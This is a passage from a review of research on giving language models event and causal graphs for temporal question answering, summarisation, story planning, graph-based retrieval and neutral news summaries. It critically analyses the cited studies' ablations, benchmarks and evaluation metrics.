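Here c is a trace, P(a\*) is the probability a model assigns to the right answer given that trace, and P̄(a′) is the average probability it assigns to the wrong answers. The weight γ controls how much the contrast between right and wrong answers affects the score. Traces with higher scores are more likely to enter the training set, but the choice is partly random to keep some variety.

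The model trains on correct timelines but uses its own imperfect ones to answer new questions. To prepare it for this, the researchers removed irrelevant events from the training timelines and reworded some relations. They also made copies with new names and shifted dates so that the model would learn the method rather than the particular facts.

The ablations, which add the parts of the system one at a time, show how much each contributes on TGQA. All these versions use Llama 2 13B with fine-tuning:

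| Training | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Story, answer only | 55.0% |
| Story, ordinary written steps | 64.6% |
| Temporal graph | 67.5% |
| Graph and selected steps | 72.3% |
| The same, with altered training graphs | 78.2% |
| The same, with date order and time gaps supplied | 79.7% |

The full system beats ordinary written steps by 15.1 points, but only 2.9 of these come from the move to the graph. The graph's effect could be larger, because the label for the version that introduces it doesn't make clear whether the model also wrote steps. If it didn't, the fairer comparison is with the 55.0% for answers alone, which would put the graph's contribution at 12.5 points. No version applies the selected steps and altered training data to the original stories, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining improvement needs a graph.

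The prompt in the last row also helps with the arithmetic by listing the dates in order, the differences between them and the order of those differences. It already contains much of the calculation needed to tell which event lasted longer.

Xiong and colleagues checked 100 traces from each version by hand. With prompting alone, 31% contained a mistake about outside knowledge, such as placing 1978 after 1983, and 10% went wrong because of an error in the graph. In the final version, these rates were 4% and 5%.

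They also tested the system on TimeQA and TempReason, two sets of questions about Wikipedia material. GPT-4 had one worked example and answered from the original text:

| Test | Llama 2 13B, trained on steps | TG-LLM | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGQA | 64.6% | 79.7% | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| TimeQA, easier | 55.0% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 66.2% |
| TimeQA, harder | 33.2% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 61.8% |
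| TempReason, event at a given time | 25.6% | 42.4% | 45.4% | 38.8% |
| TempReason, order of events | 28.5% | 35.6% | 43.1% | 35.2% |

TG-LLM made a small model competitive with GPT-4, although the better of GPT-4's scores was higher on four of the five tests. The largest gain over ordinary training was 30 points on the harder TimeQA questions, where the model has to compare a date in the question with different dates in the text. Part of this gain reflects a weak baseline. The same Llama model scored 43.4% on these questions when it was only given a worked example in the prompt, so ordinary training had made it worse.

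Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's scores on TGQA and the harder TimeQA questions but lowered them on the other three tests, including the easier TimeQA questions, which mostly require finding a stated fact. The results were similar on the early graph puzzles, where reasoning in steps helped PaLM count edges but not copy out a list of neighbours.

Xiong and colleagues could have checked whether a strong model needs the training by asking GPT-4 to write a timeline first, but they didn't. *AdapTime* (2026) prompts a model to generate a timeline for the question, answer a set of sub-questions and give a final answer, which the model can then review against the text. Four versions of the prompts scored between 50.2% and 50.9% on TempReason's questions about a given time, and between 52.1% and 53.3% on those about the order of events, so the exact wording evidently matters little. The scores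 don't isolate the effect of the timeline, because the method also splits up the question and can recheck the answer.

### Adding a type to each event

An event graph can also describe what usually happens, by relating types of events rather than particular events. Such a graph is called an event schema. For example, "The council closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks" is a particular event, and its type might be "restrict access". Tao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Event Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested whether adding a correct schema to the prompt helps.

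In the first task of Tao and colleagues' benchmark, EV2, a model chooses which of four events has a given relation to another event. In the second, it chooses the relation between two events from three options. GPT-4 wrote a short story for each schema, and human annotators corrected the stories and the graphs. Tao and colleagues then added every event's type, and the relations between the types, to the prompts of eleven models. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.4 points on the first task and 6.6 on the second. Every model improved on both tasks, but GPT-4 gained only 4.1 and 2.2 points.

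The original prompts already contained event relations, so this doesn't show that adding them helps. A sample prompt gives each event a number and a full sentence, then lists relations such as "event9" being a subevent of "event30". The schema has the same relations as the story, so it mainly added a short, meaningful label for each event.

Tao and colleagues also asked the same kinds of questions using only the event types, without the story. These scores for the first task suggest how some models used the labels:

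| Model | Types only | Story only | Story and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 66.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 62.1% | 63.8% | 74.3% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 55.8% | 31.0% | 57.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.9% | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.1% | 29.7% | 44.0% |

The last three models did little better than guessing when they had the story and numbered events. With the types added, they scored almost the same as with the types alone, so they probably ignored the story and answered from the types. Qwen2 seems to have used both the story and the types, since it scored about ten points higher with both than with either alone.

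The labels were also correct, because annotators had checked them. Tao and colleagues asked five of the models to produce the types and relations themselves, choosing the types from a list. GPT-4 did best, but its relations had an F1 of only 41 on the first task and 53 on the second. A schema that a model wrote for itself would therefore contain many errors, and the study didn't test whether it would still help.

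### When the passage gets in the way

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested graphs that models extracted themselves. They generated about 2,500 short stories from known chains of causes and asked models whether one event caused another. Some stories followed the order of events, while others started with the final effect, as in "The council reopened one lane because the owners had protested. They had protested because their shops had lost trade."

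GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories but much worse on the reversed ones, where it tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning barely helped. But when GPT-4o extracted the whole causal graph and the researchers read the answers from it, it was as accurate on reversed stories as on forward ones. The model could evidently recover the right order from the text, even though it often failed to when answering a single question.

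When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own graph together with the story, the entire gain on reversed stories disappeared. They suspect that the model went back to its shortcut once it could see the story again.

When GPT-4o had a story that contradicted common sense, it often answered from its general knowledge instead. In one such story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep and then to happiness. The model did much better when it answered from the graph alone. Longer stories made its direct answers worse but had little effect on its answers from the graph.

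The comparison slightly favours the graph. To build it, the model was given a list of events to arrange in a chain, which rules out many possible mistakes. In a chain, every event directly or indirectly causes every later one, so getting the order right is enough to answer any question. This can't be the whole explanation, because performance fell only slightly on stories with branching causes.

These results support answering from the graph alone only when the graph covers the events in the question and the text is likely to mislead the model. Each TORQUESTRA graph leaves out several events, and in TAG-EQA, QwQ scored best when given both the graph and the passage.

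Newer models still have this difficulty. *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes TCR-Agent, a system that works with off-the-shelf models. The model extracts a causal graph with dates and a reason for every edge, and doesn't connect events only because they happened around the same time. A program then removes cycles and contradictions. For a question such as "Would the lane have reopened if the owners had not protested?", the program deletes the protest or the edges leading out of it. The model receives the edited graph as text alongside the passage, checks one against the other, answers, and reviews its answer.

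TCR-Agent beat the other training-free methods on TempoCausal, the researchers' own benchmark. But the researchers also found that external graph constraints and chain-of-thought can improve the intermediate steps without improving the deeper causal deductions. Yamin and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o, which extracted a good graph but didn't use it properly once it also had the story.

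Yang and colleagues trained their second system, TCR-Former, to use the structure. A small encoder turns the events in a passage into vectors, and an 8-billion-parameter model reads those vectors along with the text. Its accuracy was 16.5% higher than that of the best existing method, and it outperformed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But TCR-Former was trained for this kind of task, while the two larger models are general-purpose, so its lead over them is better evidence for specialised training than for adding a graph to the prompt.

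## Writing summaries, stories and answers from document-level graphs

A graph can improve or worsen a summary in more ways than it can the answer to a yes/no question about the bridge. The question has one right answer, while writing a summary requires selecting events and connecting them.

### What changes in the text

The two summaries below are constructed examples, not model output. Suppose a newspaper tells the bridge story backwards, and a model that has only the article writes:

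> One lane of the bridge is open again. Shop owners had protested about the closure, which followed a storm.

With the bridge graph in the prompt as well, it might write:

> A storm damaged the bridge, so the council closed it. Shops lost trade as a result, which led their owners to protest. The protest helped get one lane reopened.

The second summary includes the damage and the loss of trade, which are missing from the first. It starts with the storm and follows the "before" edges. It also uses causal wording ("so", "as a result", "led"), while the first summary uses only "followed" to link the closure to the storm. The verb can also depend on the graph, since an "enables" edge suggests "helped" and a "causes" edge might have produced "forced the council to reopen one lane".

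But the claim that the protest helped is an annotator's inference, and the summary presents it as a fact. The same graph has therefore reduced omissions and added an unsupported claim. (Lei and Huang use this kind of steering to make news summaries more neutral.)

### Listing events before summarising

The simplest method has no edges. In *Chain-of-event prompting for multi-document summarization by large language models*, Bao, Li and Cao (2024) address the problem that models asked for a concise summary of several documents still include unimportant details. Their method has the model list the specific events, rewrite them in more general terms, pick out the ones that the documents share and write a summary from those. With three reports about the bridge, "the council closed the bridge" and "officials shut the crossing" would both become "bridge closure". A detail in only one report would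 probably drop out. According to *From Instruction to Output* (2026), the last step orders the events by time or importance.

Bao and colleagues tested this on two datasets with ChatGLM2-6B, a small model, and report that it produced more concise and accurate summaries than other common prompts. In *Chain of Knowledge Graph*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the method, which is designed to leave things out, leaves out too much.

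With their own prompt, the model builds the graph itself. It lists the key entities, links them with verbs or adjectives, looks for further links and scores the strength of each link from 1 to 10. It then grades the whole graph on the same scale and starts again if the grade is below 7. Otherwise, it writes the summary from both the graph and the documents.

Lim and colleagues compared the prompts using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 sets of news articles and 100 sets of peer reviews. The plain prompt simply asked for a summary:

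| Measure | Plain prompt | Chain-of-event | Chain of Knowledge Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: ROUGE-1 | 0.417 | 0.360 | 0.418 |
| News: METEOR | 0.266 | 0.195 | 0.269 |
| News: coherence | 4.301 | 4.467 | 4.555 |
| News: consistency | 4.630 | 4.644 | 4.685 |
| Reviews: coherence | 3.923 | 3.786 | 4.090 |
| Reviews: consistency | 2.240 | 2.047 | 2.107 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, and METEOR is similar but makes some allowance for meaning. The graph prompt scored almost the same as the plain prompt on both. It lost less information than chain-of-event did, but there is no sign that it omitted less than the plain prompt. Chain-of-event's lower overlap is partly to be expected, because its prompt aims for brevity.

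A language model scored the summaries for coherence and for consistency, which is whether their facts agree with the source. The graph prompt improved coherence on both datasets, but consistency rose only slightly on news and fell on reviews, so these results don't show a general reduction in invented facts. Lim and colleagues attribute the weaker review results to the step that expands the graph. This is plausible, because a model told to look for more links may add some that the source doesn't support.

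The graph prompt had its best result in a test where the researchers put unrelated articles before and after the relevant ones. Its scores fell less than those of the plain and chain-of-event prompts. Listing the main entities first may help the model ignore the unrelated articles.

It is unclear how much the quality check contributes, since the model grades its own graph, as in CALLMSAE. Lim and colleagues don't report how many graphs scored below 7, and they didn't test a version without the check.

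### Does the text follow the graph?

A program could turn every edge into a sentence like "the closure causes the loss of trade". The result would omit and invent nothing, but few people would want to read it. A language model can combine edges and vary the wording, but it may drop or change some edges.

*Narrating Causal Graphs with Large Language Models* (Phatak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied how GPT-3 turns graphs into text, using two maps of expert opinion, one on youth suicide and one on obesity. Each edge shows that one factor increases or decreases another. The researchers cut the maps into pieces of two to four nodes, and eight people wrote sentences describing the pieces. Four sizes of GPT-3 then did the same, either with edges labeled "increases" or "decreases" or with a neutral connector, in which case the model had to infer whether one factor increased or decreased the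 other.

These are the scores of the largest model on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order:

| Training | Obesity, labels | Obesity, no labels | Suicide, labels | Suicide, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.665 | 0.601 | 0.681 | 0.677 |
| Three examples | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.529 |
| No examples | 0.422 | 0.426 | 0.370 | 0.429 |

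The labels helped when the model was given examples. Without examples, they made no difference to results on obesity and worsened results on suicide, perhaps because the model couldn't use the unfamiliar notation. Three examples gave much of the benefit of fine-tuning on more than 300.

These scores are a poor measure of whether the text follows the graph. "The protest failed to reopen the lane" scores 0.86 out of 1 against "The protest helped to reopen the lane", because six of the seven words match. Phatak and colleagues acknowledge that texts with opposite causal claims can both score highly.

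Two people also chose between sentences written with and without labels, judging faithfulness (whether the model invented anything) and coverage (whether it left anything out). They preferred the labelled versions on faithfulness in all four comparisons, by 69% to 31% in three of them, and on coverage in three of the four. But the percentages are all consistent with only 26 judgements per comparison, and the two judges agreed less often than chance would predict on most of the fine-tuned sentences. The labels probably reduced both kinds of error, but the evidence is weak, and it shows only which version the judges preferred, not how often either version contained errors.

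Longer graphs give a model more chances to skip an edge. For some of their test stories, Yamin and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o write one or two sentences for each causal link in turn. They included the previous link's text in each prompt and used a further prompt to check whether the sentences followed logically and expressed the chain. In the bridge example, the model would first write about how the damage led to the closure, then about how the closure led to the loss of trade. This takes more calls than writing the whole story at once but makes a faulty sentence easier to find.

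### Planning a story

Planning a story is easier in one respect, because the planner can invent a missing cause. *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes PLOTTER, a system in which a model turns a short premise into a graph of events and a graph of characters. The edges between events represent causes, foreshadowing or suspense. Three further prompts produce criticisms of the theme, the characters and the plot, which the model uses to edit the graphs.

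In one example, the hero went straight from defeat to a triumphant climax. The character critic objected to the sudden change, so the system added an event in which he turns his guilt into resolve. A second objection led to three more events, including a reconciliation with his partner.

A program rejects any edit that creates a causal loop or leaves an event off every path from the beginning to the ending. These rules make sense for a plot, but the second would harm a news summary. If the article on the bridge also reported an unconnected burst pipe, the program would have to delete a real event or accept a false link.

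After up to three rounds of editing, the system writes the graph out as an ordered plan and produces a script scene by scene. Gu and colleagues compared the scripts with those from three other planning methods on 50 premises. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and a smaller human study largely agreed with it. The table gives PLOTTER's wins and losses on narrative quality, as percentages of full scripts:

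| Writing model | Plan-and-write | Dramatron | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72–28 | 74–16 | 92–8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94–6 | 48–52 | 84–16 |
| Qwen3 | 88–12 | 64–36 | 78–22 |

Incoherence apparently fell in most of these comparisons, except for DeepSeek R1 against Dramatron. Length doesn't explain the wins, since all the methods produced about 10,000 words. Results were mixed on faithfulness to the premise, the closest equivalent here to avoiding invented facts. DOC was more faithful at the storyline stage with all three models, while PLOTTER was more faithful in the complete scripts.

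Gu and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that planning on a graph rather than in text is crucial, because the baselines also lack the three critics. The full system won more than 80% of comparisons with a version that kept the initial graph but dropped the criticism and editing. Much of the benefit therefore comes from revision, and the same critics might have improved an ordinary outline just as much. A script takes 171 model calls and costs $1.68. More revision isn't always better, since after the third round the wording became less varied and more of the edits broke the rules.

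Other planners use graphs differently. *STORYTELLER* (2025) builds a plot from nodes with a subject, a verb and an object, like "council closes bridge". *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a system that draws a branching graph of possible events and has a model choose one path through it. It also describes DOME, which records a long story's past events and their times in a graph so that the model can look them up later.

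### Answering from a collection, and judges that prefer longer answers

A large archive won't fit in a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds the passages most similar to a question and puts only those in the prompt. GraphRAG systems first extract a graph from the whole archive, usually one that links people, places and things rather than events, and use it to choose or summarise the material for the prompt.

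Early evaluations often asked a language model to pick the better of two answers. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by comparing a graph system called LightRAG with itself. The result should have been a tie, but the judge favoured whichever answer came first, and the win rates could differ by over 30 points. Length mattered even more, since an extra 25 tokens in answers averaging about 200 could create a gap of over 50 points. Such a judge might well choose the second bridge summary simply because it has 30 words and the first has 19.

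Many of the test questions were also unsuitable. One set about a Harry Potter novel included a question on how to predict box-office success.

Zeng and colleagues wrote new questions based on the text and a graph of it. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, had the system with the shorter answer write a longer one, allowed ties and repeated the comparison 25 times. On a collection of agricultural texts, LightRAG's win rate against plain retrieval fell from an original 66.7% to 39.1%. Ties account for some of the drop, but plain retrieval won more often than LightRAG. The best of the three graph systems still beat plain retrieval, by less than ten points. Because the questions came partly from a graph, they may have favoured the graph systems.

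Newer judge models are still biased by the order of the summaries they compare, but less so. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, swapped the order of meeting summaries shown to the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, one graph system won 97% of comparisons on comprehensiveness in one order and 12% in the other. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 12%.

### Where the graph wins and loses

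Questions with known answers avoid most of these problems. Han and colleagues gave plain retrieval and several graph systems the same documents and had Llama 3.1 8B answer. HippoRAG2, one of the strongest graph systems, uses its graph to find original passages:

| Questions | Plain retrieval | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts (Natural Questions) | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Several facts (HotpotQA) | 60.0 | 63.0 |
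| Several facts (MultiHop-RAG) | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| – comparisons | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| – time | 30.7 | 49.9 |
| – no answer in the documents | 96.0 | 85.7 |

The first two rows are F1 scores and the rest are accuracies. The graph scored lower than plain retrieval on single-fact questions and higher on questions that combine several facts, with by far its largest gain on questions about time. The last two rows suggest a partial explanation. With plain retrieval, the model may have replied too often that it had insufficient information, which would help on unanswerable questions and hurt on the others. A graph system that supplied only high-level summaries was an extreme case of the opposite, scoring 53.3% on questions about time but just 19.3% on questions with no answer.

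The amount of text in the prompt also affects scores. Another of the graph systems used 9,770 tokens per question, compared with 3,631 for plain retrieval. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the graph system scored 71.2% and plain retrieval 65.8%. When Han and colleagues let plain retrieval use about as many tokens, it reached 71.0%, though the graph system kept an advantage of about five points on questions about time.

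Systems that put only the graph's relations in the prompt did poorly, with an F1 of 25.0 on HotpotQA. About a third of the answers weren't in the graph, a common problem when an incomplete graph replaces the text.

Plain retrieval generally matched or beat the graph systems at summaries that answer a specific question. On a set of stories, plain retrieval and HippoRAG2 both had 9.8% word-pair overlap with human summaries, while the system that used high-level summaries had 5.5%. That system had beaten plain retrieval in the paper that introduced it, but the evaluation there used broad questions and a language model as judge. When Han and colleagues averaged GPT-5.4's verdicts over both orders of presenting the summaries, the system's meeting summaries won 57% of comparisons on diversity and 3% on comprehensiveness.

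Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, found a similar division using old novels and medical guidelines. On questions about the novels that needed complex reasoning, HippoRAG2 scored 53.4% and plain retrieval 42.9%, both with prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens. On simple facts, HippoRAG2 scored 60.1% and plain retrieval 60.9%. On the medical texts, HippoRAG2 led by only about three points on complex reasoning (62.0% to 58.6%) and was also slightly ahead on simple facts (66.3% to 64.7%).

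For longer answers, greater accuracy could come with more omissions. Microsoft's graph system wrote the most accurate summaries of the novels, at 64.4% against 51.3% for plain retrieval, but covered less of the relevant evidence (75.6% against 83.6%). On creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article, some graph systems made far fewer unsupported statements. The highest faithfulness score on the novels was 71.5%, against 49.2% for plain retrieval, but that system's prompts were about eight times as long. HippoRAG2, which used short prompts, scored only 49.8% on the novels, but on the medical texts it scored 58.8% against 36.7% for plain retrieval.

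Later work hasn't shown that one approach is better overall. In November, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) still described the comparisons as mixed and said graphs were more useful for questions that combine facts or need an overview.

### Relations in the prompt, or more passages

These systems differ in many ways, so Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, used one extracted graph in two ways. In one condition, they added up to eight relations from the graph to the passages already in the prompt. In the other, they left the relations out and used the graph to find up to two more passages. They tested four models on 50 questions of each kind:

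| Use of the graph | Linked Wikipedia articles | Several research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Relations in the prompt | −4 to +6 points | −4 to +8 points |
| Extra passages | +12 to +22 points | +4 to +28 points |

Using the graph to find more passages helped every model on both sets. Adding relations gave no consistent gain in accuracy and generally made answers less faithful to the evidence. This is strong evidence that restating a passage as a graph is not useful in itself, at least for facts about people and things. If the prompt already contains the whole article about the bridge, there are no more passages to find, so the graph can only be used to add relations.

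The gains from extra passages depend on a sparse baseline, since plain retrieval supplied only three short passages. Those contained all the necessary evidence for 22% of the Wikipedia questions, and the graph raised this to 46%. The method had little effect on questions where plain retrieval had already found all the evidence. This is consistent with missing evidence being the problem, but it doesn't show that a graph is the best way to find it.

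Relations can help when they add new information. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), adding each item's relations to the end of its description as plain text improved ordinary retrieval on every measure, probably because the relations supplied facts missing from the descriptions. A graph extracted from the descriptions themselves gave very inconsistent results.

A model can also find missing evidence by searching again. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared plain retrieval with five graph systems while letting the model search several times and revise its queries. Repeated searching greatly improved plain retrieval and narrowed the gap with the graph systems, especially for models trained to search. The graph systems still did better on complex questions that combine several facts, and their searches were more stable. But in Han and colleagues' tests, building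 the graph took over 90 minutes for one system, compared with about two minutes to prepare the same documents for plain retrieval. The extra time is easier to justify for an archive that people will question many times.

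## Writing neutral summaries of slanted news

A summary can get every fact right and still be slanted if it keeps only the facts that suit one side or describes them in loaded words. Lei and Huang expected an event graph to help a model identify these choices in news articles and write more neutral summaries. Measured slant fell sharply in their GPT experiments, but nearly three-quarters of the drop with GPT-3.5 came from putting one example in the prompt.

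### One story and three articles

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *NeuS*. They collected 3,564 stories from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American reports of the same story side by side, along with a neutral summary by an expert. For each story, a system reads three articles and tries to write a summary like the expert's. In one example from the paper, each article is only one to three sentences long.

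Lee and colleagues distinguish informational bias, which uses extra or speculative details that change the reader's impression, from lexical bias, which uses loaded words. When Donald Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, a right-leaning headline mentioned "corruption concerns" (informational) and described the aid as "stalled" (lexical), while a left-leaning one said he had ordered a "hold". In the bridge story, a newspaper hostile to the council might add that the mayor was on holiday at the time, or call the closure a "blow" to shops.

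The summariser can also add its own slant. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the source reported that Trump had called a news story "phony", and a model added that he had called the outlet "dishonest" and "fake news".

### Scoring loaded words

To measure lexical bias, Lee and colleagues use a list of words that people have rated from 0 to 1 for valence (how pleasant the word is) and arousal (how intense it is). The score for a summary S is

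arousal(S) = Σ a(w)

where a(w) is the arousal rating of word w. The sum covers only words that are missing from the expert's summary and have a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35.

Suppose the expert writes "The council reopened one lane after a protest" and a model writes "The council reopened one lane after a controversial closure that was a blow to shops." *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists "controversial" with a valence of 0.27 and an arousal of 0.89, and "blow" with 0.32 and 0.75. If no other new word is emotional enough to count, the score is the sum of the two arousal ratings, 0.89 + 0.75 = 1.64. If the expert had also written "controversial", the score would be 0.75.

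Leaving out the expert's words is sensible, because a neutral report of a massacre has to use some unpleasant words. The score also matches human judgement fairly well. In a test with 50 pairs of summaries, people from outside the United States were asked which summary was more biased, and their choice matched the score's 80% of the time.

The score is a sum, so longer summaries tend to score higher. The source articles averaged 10.40 and an ordinary news summariser's output averaged 3.32, but much of that drop may reflect the shorter text. A model that imitates the expert's wording also gets a lower score automatically. The cut-offs miss some loaded words. "Stalled", one of Lee and colleagues' examples of lexical bias, wouldn't count because its valence is 0.37. A summary can also score zero if it leaves out one side's case but uses calm language.

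### Scoring political slant

For informational bias, Lei and Huang trained a classifier to label articles as left, centre or right. They feed it a summary and calculate

polarisation = p(left) + p(right) = 1 − p(centre)

which they report as a percentage. A score of 0 means that the classifier is sure the summary is centrist, and 100 means that it is sure the summary is not. The score doesn't show which way a summary leans.

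The training data come from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), for which Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. About 97% of the articles have the same label as their outlet, so a classifier can do well by recognising the outlet's style. When Baly and colleagues tested for this, the classifier's F1 was 80.19 if it had seen other articles from the same outlets in training and 35.53 if the outlets were new. On new outlets, it was also right less often than a program that always gave the most common label.

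Lei and Huang cite an F1 of 80.19 as proof that their classifier is valid, but that score is for outlets in the training data. A summary written by a language model doesn't come from any of those outlets, so the results on new outlets are more relevant, and on those the classifier is close to useless. "Centre" is also a political position with its own choice of facts and words, so it isn't free of slant.

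The high scores are particularly hard to interpret. Left and right articles make up 71.9% of the data, so a classifier that ignored the text and gave each label a probability equal to its share of the data would score every summary at about 72. GPT-3.5's ordinary summaries scored 77.3 and GPT-4's 75.9. These scores could mean that the summaries are strongly partisan, or that the classifier is very uncertain how to label them.

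### What each part of the graph should expose

Slanted sentences often look factual when they stand alone. Lei and Huang observed this in their 2024 work on finding biased sentences, and it is their main reason for looking at how events are connected. They expect three parts of the graph to help with summaries.

The links between events in an article should show its framing. One newspaper might report that a closure caused shops' losses, while another stresses that a storm made the closure necessary. Both links can be true, but they suggest different people to blame.

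Links between articles should show which events each paper chose to report. If all three papers report the closure and only one reports the mayor's holiday, the holiday has no link to the other articles, and the model might therefore leave it out. Omitting unlinked events is a useful rule of thumb but a risky one, because the other two papers may have ignored an important fact that embarrassed their own side.

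Moral labels should show opinion. In the paper's main example, three outlets report that a court refused to reinstate Trump's travel ban. In the right-leaning article, Vice President Mike Pence promises to "protect" Americans, which gets the label "care". The left-leaning article describes Trump as challenging constitutional checks on his power, which gets the label "subversion".

These signals are sparse and often wrong. The average graph has 2.8 events with a moral label and 3.4 links between articles, and the extractor's low scores show that the moral labels are unreliable. The table of events has columns for a code, a word and a moral label but none for the article or its politics, so the model has to infer which side reported what.

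### Two different experiments

Lei and Huang put all their results in one table, but the models differ in both input and training. Two smaller models, Llama-2 7B and LED (a version of Longformer that can write text), receive the extracted graph as tables and a soft prompt, and they train on 2,452 stories with expert summaries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 get neither the extracted graph nor the training. Lei and Huang prompt them to explain the events and their relations and then write the summary, so any graph is one the models write themselves in ordinary prose. The prompt covers the four kinds of relation but not moral labels.

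None of the prompts specifies that the summary should be neutral. The plain version reads "Please summarize the given text." The graph prompt for Llama-2 and LED states that events and their relations are important for summarisation and explains the tables, then ends with the same request. A model therefore has to learn from the expert summaries, in training or in the prompt, that its summary should be neutral.

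### One example does most of the work

These are the results for the GPT models. ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a summary shares with the expert's:

| Model and prompt | Polarisation | Arousal | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain request | 77.3 | 5.52 | 16.3 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 44.3 | 4.08 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5, one example and graph reasoning | 32.4 | 3.62 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 75.9 | 5.34 | 16.5 |
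| GPT-4, graph reasoning | 31.8 | 3.60 | 18.7 |

Comparing GPT-3.5's first and last rows overstates the graph's effect, because the graph prompt also includes an example of three articles with their expert summary and tells the model to mimic its style. Polarisation falls by 44.9 points between those rows, but the example alone lowers it by 33.0 points, or 73% of the total. The example also accounts for 76% of the fall in arousal.

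The remaining 11.9 points are still a substantial improvement, and graph reasoning accounts for most of the small rise in ROUGE-2. But this step also makes the model write a long explanation before its summary and adds a similar explanation of the example's articles, so a prompt that asked for the main facts of each article, without any relations, might have worked just as well. The 73% also depends on the order of the comparison, because Lei and Huang didn't test graph reasoning without an example.

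The example probably has such a large effect because it shows GPT-3.5 what an AllSides summary looks like. If it made the summaries shorter, that alone would tend to lower arousal. A change of style could also lower polarisation, even if the summaries included the same facts. Lei and Huang don't report the summaries' length or try different examples.

The table has no row for GPT-4 with only an example, so its fall of 44 points can't be divided in the same way and shouldn't be attributed entirely to the graph.

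### Small gains after training

The trained models start from a much lower level of measured slant:

| Graph input | Llama-2 polarisation | Llama-2 arousal | LED polarisation | LED arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 2.81 | 32.0 | 2.45 |
| Tables | 28.2 | 2.53 | 29.8 | 2.12 |
| Soft prompt | 28.0 | 2.50 | 29.8 | 2.17 |
| Both | 27.9 | 2.46 | 28.1 | 1.97 |

Llama-2 without a graph scored slightly lower on polarisation than GPT-4 with graph reasoning. This is probably because Llama-2 was trained on the expert summaries, but there is no score from before training to confirm it. Adding the graph as both tables and a soft prompt lowered Llama-2's polarisation by only 2.4 points. The tables accounted for 2.1 of those points, so the soft prompt helped Llama-2 little on this measure.

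The graph helped more with content. Llama-2's ROUGE-2 rose from 19.3 to 22.3 and LED's from 18.6 to 20.7. Both models improved on every measure when they had the full graph, so chance is less likely to explain all of the gains. But the test set has only 307 stories, and the paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error.

These results also don't show how a graph would affect an off-the-shelf model. The paper's settings show that Llama-2 was trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights, so it could have learned how to use the tables. The paper nevertheless describes the model as frozen when explaining the method.

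It is also unclear how much lower the scores could go, because Lei and Huang never ran the expert summaries through their classifier. If those summaries also score around 28, the trained models have no room left to improve. If they score 35, the graph is lowering the models' scores below the expert level they are meant to match.

Liu and colleagues measured the expert summaries with a different version of the arousal score. They had a language model pick out the words that express an attitude, and they kept words that also appear in the expert's summary. The source articles scored 2.44 and the expert summaries 1.48, so a neutral summary of political news evidently still contains some emotional words.

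Their own system, NeutraSum, scored 1.72 on this measure without any graph. It adds two penalties to ordinary training. One pulls summaries towards the experts' style and away from partisan articles, and the other is

|sim(S, L) − sim(S, R)|

where sim is the similarity between two vectors, S represents the summary, and L and R represent left-leaning and right-leaning articles. This penalty is zero when the summary is equally similar to both sides. It would also be zero for a summary of a cake recipe, so the system needs the usual training on expert summaries as well. The benefit was modest, since a similar model without the penalties scored 1.82. These numbers aren't comparable with Lei and Huang's, but they show that changing the training objective is another way to get small improvements.

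Lei and Huang's comparison with the original NeuS system also has a problem, because they probably copied its scores from a paper that used a different test set. They report arousal scores for NeuS of 1.69 for positive words, 0.83 for negative words and 2.53 in total. These are exactly the figures Lee and colleagues had published for 1,188 stories, but Lei and Huang used 307. Their scores for some other older systems differ from the published ones, as one would expect with different stories. The comparison between Llama-2 with and without a graph doesn't have this problem.

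### Which parts of the graph help

Lei and Huang also gave Llama-2 different parts of the graph:

| Graph information | Polarisation | Arousal | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 2.81 | 19.3 |
| Events with moral labels | 29.1 | 2.51 | 20.7 |
| Relations within articles | 28.6 | 2.68 | 21.3 |
| Links between articles | 28.2 | 2.60 | 20.8 |
| Everything | 27.9 | 2.46 | 22.3 |

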